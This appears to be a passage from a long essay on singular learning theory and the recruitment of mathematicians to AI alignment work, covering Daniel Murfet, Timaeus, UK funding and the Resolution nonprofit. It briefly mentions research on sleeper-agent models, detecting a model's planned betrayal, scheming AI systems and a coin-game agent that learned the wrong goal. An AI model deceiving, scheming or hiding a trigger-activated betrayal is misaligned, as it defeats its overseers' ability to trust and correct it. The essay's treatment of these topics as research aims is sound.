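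Murfet hopes for quantities, like the learning coefficient, that would measure this kind of robustness in real networks, so that a developer could tell deep structures from shallow ones before conditions change. In 2024 he said he and his colleagues had ideas for how to do this, but he called the whole account a "motivating story" without much support yet. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a geometer and the position paper's first author, was working on some of the mathematics it would need.

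### Is theory needed at all?

AI developers built today's systems largely by trial and error, without much theory, and one could object that they might be able to align them the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer this objection with the history of steam engines. Tinkerers built the early engines, but as engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and thermodynamics became necessary for safety. Murfet, a co-author, had used thermodynamics in the earlier interview as an example of something worth studying for its own sake, but the paper uses it to argue that theory is necessary. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel with steam engines in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

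The analogy supports the claim that theory eventually helps, but people also made a lot of progress without theory and learned a lot from accidents. The argument for starting early therefore depends on AI accidents being much harder to recover from than a burst boiler.

Another reason Murfet distrusts trial and error is that he thinks deep learning succeeded because it was "in some sense, easy", and that AI companies may be wrong to take their success as a sign that alignment will be easy too. In a forum comment, he compares the future of the field to physics, where intuition stopped working at very small scales and physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics. Filan was not convinced by his account of the companies' optimism. He thought the optimists mostly believe that the key to alignment is in the data and that they only need to find a way to use it. Murfet starts from a similar view,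 but doubts they can do this reliably without understanding what the data does.

A more pessimistic objection is that nobody will ever understand these systems well enough, so the effort should go into safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability has made recent progress, and that astronomers worked out what happens inside stars they could never visit. But they admit it is "quite plausible" that the understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

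### "The pudding has yet to arrive"

Other critics doubted singular learning theory (SLT) in particular. After attending the Berkeley summit, Skalse (2023) wrote in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain generalisation in neural networks at all. That would be a serious problem for the alignment case, which is almost entirely about generalisation.

The most useful exchange took place in July 2024, in the comments on Järviniemi (2024), *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*. One commenter, who had written about how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, could not think of any application that was both plausible and considerably useful. The commenter was not persuaded by the experiments because researchers could have learned the same things more directly. For example, they could find out when a small Transformer acquires an ability by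 testing for it at different points in training.

Murfet replied that the experiments should be judged as checks of the theory in cases where the answer could be found by other means, so that people could later rely on the theory where no such check exists. He argued that a theory that has passed experimental tests supports far more conclusions than isolated experiments do, and that machine learning is full of one-off results that led nowhere. He could also cite his mid-2023 prediction, based on the free energy formula, of stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the learning coefficient falls. He and his colleagues later found such stages in small Transformers.

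The critic accepted that the theory made correct predictions but said this did not make it useful. Murfet partly agreed. As a mathematician, he felt that the work had already come 99% of the way from abstract theory to practice, but he admitted that its usefulness had yet to be shown ("the pudding has yet to arrive").

They did agree on what would count as evidence for SLT. Murfet asked whether it would help if SLT made nontrivial claims about what instruction tuning and RLHF do to models, and experiments then confirmed them. The critic said that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would change their view a lot. The critic also helped Murfet's case by noting that researchers do not have a scheming AI system to experiment on, so methods that look inside such a system may need "fundamental advances in science" before anyone can trust them.

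Murfet said at the time that the next projects would include safety training and "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears. That November, in Filan's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said he hoped to detect a planned betrayal by a model "someday".

The later work on susceptibilities, *Patterning* and regret provides part of the case that this mathematics matters for alignment. But none of those results is a surprising prediction about safety training that turned out to be true, which is the result Murfet proposed in 2024.

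### Could better theory make AI more dangerous?

If the theory did become useful, someone could use its account of how data produces structure to build more capable systems. Many people in AI safety think that capabilities are already advancing too fast.

Murfet told Filan that he found this hard to think about and had no systematic way of dealing with it. He reasoned that if AI progress was about to stall until someone had a deep insight, SLT might supply that insight and do real harm. But if developers could reach dangerous capabilities without one, a little more theory would hardly help them, while it might be exactly what alignment lacked. Murfet thought the second case more likely, since progress up to then had required "essentially no theory". He said he would reconsider if progress stalled. He also thought it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a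 fairly small number of people could have prevented it with a few years of hard thought.

His bet on capabilities looks reasonable so far. AI systems were proving major theorems by 2026, so a shortage of learning theory evidently had not stopped their progress.

Recruiting more scientists carries a similar risk, which Timaeus acknowledged in its announcement. The founders replied that scientists would become interested in AI risk anyway, and that what mattered was how soon they started and what they worked on. They promised to have arrangements for managing the risk in place by the end of their first research sprint.

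*SLT for AI Safety* (2025), a later statement of the programme, says there is now "essentially no difference" between the methods that align models and those that make them more capable, apart from the choice of training data. This is a good reason to study how data shapes networks. But it also means that a tool for finding the data that makes a model honest could probably find the data that makes it better at writing code, and AI companies would have good reason to use it for both.

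## Recruiting mathematicians while AI proves theorems, 2025 and 2026

Murfet gave up a tenured post at Melbourne in early 2025. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, he writes that he left academia to direct research at Timaeus. Until then he had made his call to mathematicians mostly in talks, podcast remarks and forum comments. Within two years the call had substantial funding and the backing of an organisation that could hire some of the people who answered it.

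### Six weeks in Sydney

From 3 November to 12 December 2025, Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson ran a programme at the University of Sydney's mathematical research institute, which Williamson directs. Their premise, stated in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, was that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". The organisers aimed to work out guiding questions with help from experts close to AI development. Murfet's colleagues had thought deep learning was a fad around 2020, but now he needed to find problems for them to work on.

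Singular learning theory took up a large share of the timetable, but Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of rational agents, gave seven of the sessions. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, lectured on AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable world it might be in, with more weight on simpler worlds, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Theorists can prove things about AIXI even though no computer can run it.

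Among the other speakers, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, talked about how neural networks work. Peter Bartlett of Berkeley explained why training can work better with steps so large that the loss bounces up and down. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser spoke about verifying the output of language models with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

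Some open questions in these talks would suit a mathematician from outside the field. Ronan Hitchcock asked how long a sampler stays near the solution it is supposed to measure, and derived formulas for two special classes of loss function. Ji and colleagues later ran into this problem when their sampler moved away from the solution. Simon Pepin Lehalleur asked how the computational structure of whatever produced the data shows up in the geometry of the loss. The alignment argument depends on an answer, which SLT alone doesn't provide. Kosoy worked on what a learner should do when none of the hypotheses it can consider is true, which is nearly always the case in the real world. Her approach replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them.

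These are real questions, but they belong to several separate research programmes, and a geometer without any background would still have had to choose one first. In its *2025 End-of-year message* (2025), the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute recommended a recorded conversation between Murfet, Hutter and Cole Wyeth, a researcher from Waterloo, to people looking for an introduction.

### Grants and a new organisation

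Two British public bodies have paid for work of this kind. One is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. ARIA is evidently supporting more than one theory, since the projects include Murfet's "Singular Learning Theory for Safe AI Agents", Kosoy's research agenda, and a project on expert systems by Joar Skalse, the critic of SLT.

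The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the larger Alignment Project, worth £30 million. Edmund Lau, Murfet's former student, had moved to AISI and helped lead its call for research on learning theory. The questions in AISI's *Learning Theory* show the influence of Murfet's group. AISI asks whether local learning coefficients could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty, and whether susceptibilities could reveal what change in the training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour. It also asks which details of a training method affect the exponents of scaling laws. This is close to the question about universality that first drew Murfet to the subject.

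In June 2026, people from AISI and Timaeus launched Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its seven founders include Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at AISI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduces Irving as Resolution's chief scientist. In the launch post, Murfet is listed as head of research at Timaeus, with no separate title at Resolution. Irving was to oversee a handful of research directors, each with a good deal of freedom.

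The organisation was first called Sequent, but the founders renamed it after discovering a startup with that name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the technique from Hironaka's theorem on which Watanabe built SLT.

Resolution's founders report in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Timaeus started in 2023 with $142,000, less than a thousandth of the full grant.

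The founders say that SLT might show when to intervene in training and what to adjust, but that it can't tell developers what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get that from scalable oversight, which covers methods for judging AI work that people can't easily judge themselves, such as having AI systems debate each other.

Resolution asks theorists to apply and promises pay well above academic levels. But it does not plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for them. In an earlier comment, Murfet had supported aggressive recruitment of academics and their students. An established mathematician might now find a job at Resolution, but a doctoral student would probably have to start elsewhere, for example with MATS or the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in alignment theory for mathematicians, physicists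 and computer scientists.

### Are mathematicians now free to move?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. He had proposed that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only very slightly faster than n. Resolution's founders took the disproof as a sign that AI could now help with alignment theory. AI later settled other famous open problems.

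In the 2026 forum post *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a mathematician reports that colleagues mostly fear losing their jobs, and that many are struggling with the thought that their life's work no longer matters.

This is roughly what Murfet had warned of when he compared mathematics to a wall that machines would soon build faster than people. His colleagues had to take that on trust around 2020, but now they can see it for themselves. According to the post, its author's colleagues met warnings about AI with "incredulous stares" a year earlier, and they still stare but now also ask what they should do.

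However, they may not choose alignment. The same writer describes leading researchers going to OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for five minutes. Jacob Tsimerman, whose departure from mathematics Gowers described, also went to OpenAI, but to work on safety. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoc in Madrid, dates the move to the day of the Fields Medal. In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, the abstract for a talk at a forum for prizewinning researchers, Tsimerman offers to discuss why mathematics might play a big role in making AI safe.

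The forum post's writer mainly wants to persuade academics not to help the leading companies build more powerful AI, and calls recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal". That is a smaller request than Murfet's and probably easier to grant, since nobody has to retrain. One commenter doubted that recruitment would help, arguing that the people who saw the problem early tended to have the best strategic judgement, so average judgement falls as the field grows.

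In *AI safety for mathematicians*, alkjash argues that AI safety can use many people because it covers many connected problems, and that it should not be compared to a single target like the Riemann hypothesis.

### Will AI do the alignment mathematics too?

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) came closest to providing the entry point that the Sydney organisers wanted. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, arranged the paper by mathematical field so that readers can turn to their own, and included for each field at least one open problem that requires no experience in AI safety.

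AI systems did much of the work. Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers and drafted the sections, which Levine edited extensively. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 wrote around 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine used another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check that the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. During the check, Sol found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a computer-checked proof.

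AI proposed problems, screened them and found a mistake in a human's proof, so a mathematician thinking of changing fields might reasonably ask what is left for people to do.

In a review of Kosoy's work, Murfet writes that people who want to automate alignment research have not thought enough about "what those armies of researchers are supposed to do". Resolution's founders developed the point in June 2026, arguing that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove. They suggested that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and thought that AI models did not yet match the best human researchers in this judgement.

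One of Levine's problems shows what they mean. It concerns deep linear networks, on which Lau and Furman had tested their estimates of the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, such a network learns each pattern in its data according to

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where a is how much of the pattern it has learned, s is the pattern's full strength in the data, and τ sets the speed. Learning starts slowly because a is close to zero, speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Stronger patterns take off first, so if their take-off times are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps. Levine wants to know whether the learning coefficient rises in matching steps.

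Between drops in the loss, the network sits near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but some directions still lead downhill. Some nearby parameters always have lower loss, so the volume that defines the learning coefficient does not shrink to zero and the definition fails. Levine suggests counting only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Someone still has to decide whether that is the right quantity before a theorem about it is worth proving.

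An AI system might make that decision too, and Murfet has seen one do something similar. In a January 2025 comment on *Building AI Research Fleets*, a forum post that Hoogland co-wrote, he described giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 the draft of a paper and asking it to speculate about where the research could go. The results were usually useless. But once, in November 2024, the model described the far-reaching idea that had led him to write the paper, even though the draft didn't mention it. He didn't think any of the graduate students on the project had seen the idea as clearly.

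Murfet concluded that models already had breadth and "good taste" but lacked the technical skill to carry ideas out. Eighteen months later, Resolution's founders, including Murfet, were relying on models for technical work and on people for taste. The two views are compatible, because seeing where a set of ideas leads is easier than knowing which of many directions is worth a year's work. But Murfet also expected a model to offer him something "both fantastic and new to me" before long. Resolution plans to collect data on how experts make judgements so that models can learn from it, and if this works, taste will be a temporary reason to recruit mathematicians.

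The need for checking may last longer. A computer can verify a proof, but a bad decision about which theorem matters is much harder to catch. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. They also say that their theorems will be about simplified models, so even a formal proof will need experimental support. Someone who understands both the theorem and the real system will have to judge how much of the result holds for that system.

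On balance, the events of 2026 strengthen Murfet's case that mathematicians should leave their old work, but weaken his case that they have time to contribute to the new field. He argued that theory is most useful while people are still building AI systems. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, which would leave little time for a geometer to learn a new subject. Some of their colleagues are more pessimistic. The researchers described in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their work, but the post's author considers most safety research unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

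### What else mathematicians could do

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) calls for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy worries about the dangers of systems that model the world and make plans, so any basic question about such systems matters for alignment, even if its practical use is not obvious yet.

Traps are a good example. Much of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from its mistakes. In a world with traps, a single action can do permanent damage, so it isn't safe to try everything. The learner could instead calculate the best strategy given its beliefs, but this becomes intractable even when there are only a few simple worlds it might be in. It is also unclear what learning such a world successfully would mean.

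Kosoy has said that there are more problems ready to work on than competent researchers. Murfet has referred interested mathematicians to Kosoy's agenda and sees possible links with SLT. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda will lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution will come in time. One commenter thought that proving safety results about AIXI was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automated research.

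Commenters on the forum post about mathematicians' despair raised a more basic objection. They recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had presented alignment as a mathematical problem in the early 2010s and tried to divide it into pieces that would attract mathematicians. The institute later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. One commenter replied that alignment is more of a philosophical or conceptual problem, and doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter. In this commenter's experience, people rarely work on big unresolved questions for years without retreating to easier ones. The commenter would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence.

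This objection is weaker against SLT than against theories of ideal agents, because SLT deals with networks that exist and quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. But a sceptic could say that SLT's problems are easy to state because they leave out the hard question of what we should want an AI system to do. Resolution's founders concede that SLT can't tell developers what behaviour to aim for.

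Some questions about goals can be stated as mathematical problems. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept doing so when they moved the coin. Levine simplifies the game to a line and the agent to a two-layer network, places the coin at random in a fraction ε of the training games, and asks how likely the trained network is to go right when the coin is somewhere else. When Levine published the paper in September 2026, the answer was unknown even for a network with two hidden neurons and ε = 0. A solution would help predict which goal a network learns, though someone would still have to choose which goal it should learn.

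Mathematicians who like the subject but have doubts about SLT could work on "learning mechanics", a programme for a theory of deep learning. AISI's agenda also allows for this kind of work. It includes the question of whether a few large-scale variables could predict where training will end up, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its molecules.

Many mathematicians would rather look after their own field. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026), a working group of 16 researchers published *The Leiden Declaration* on 2 June 2026 after eight months of work, warning about the technology industry's growing influence on mathematics. At the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, speakers in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) discussed what mathematicians value about their work. *The crisis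 of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) is one of the replies to public appeals from Terence Tao and others for ideas about the field's future.

Tao's standard for success, quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, is whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions". By that standard, mathematicians still have plenty of work to do on a proof that nobody understands. Murfet's argument about the wall does little to persuade people who think this way, because they never thought the main point was to reach a result first.

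Levine accepts that understanding is valuable but adds that it has consequences outside mathematics, since students become AI engineers who use theorems as tools. Levine also thinks a mathematician can prove a theorem for its beauty and still ask what it implies for AI safety. Williamson, who organised the Sydney programme with Murfet, uses neural networks to search for mathematical examples and counterexamples, and expects this kind of experimental mathematics to flourish.
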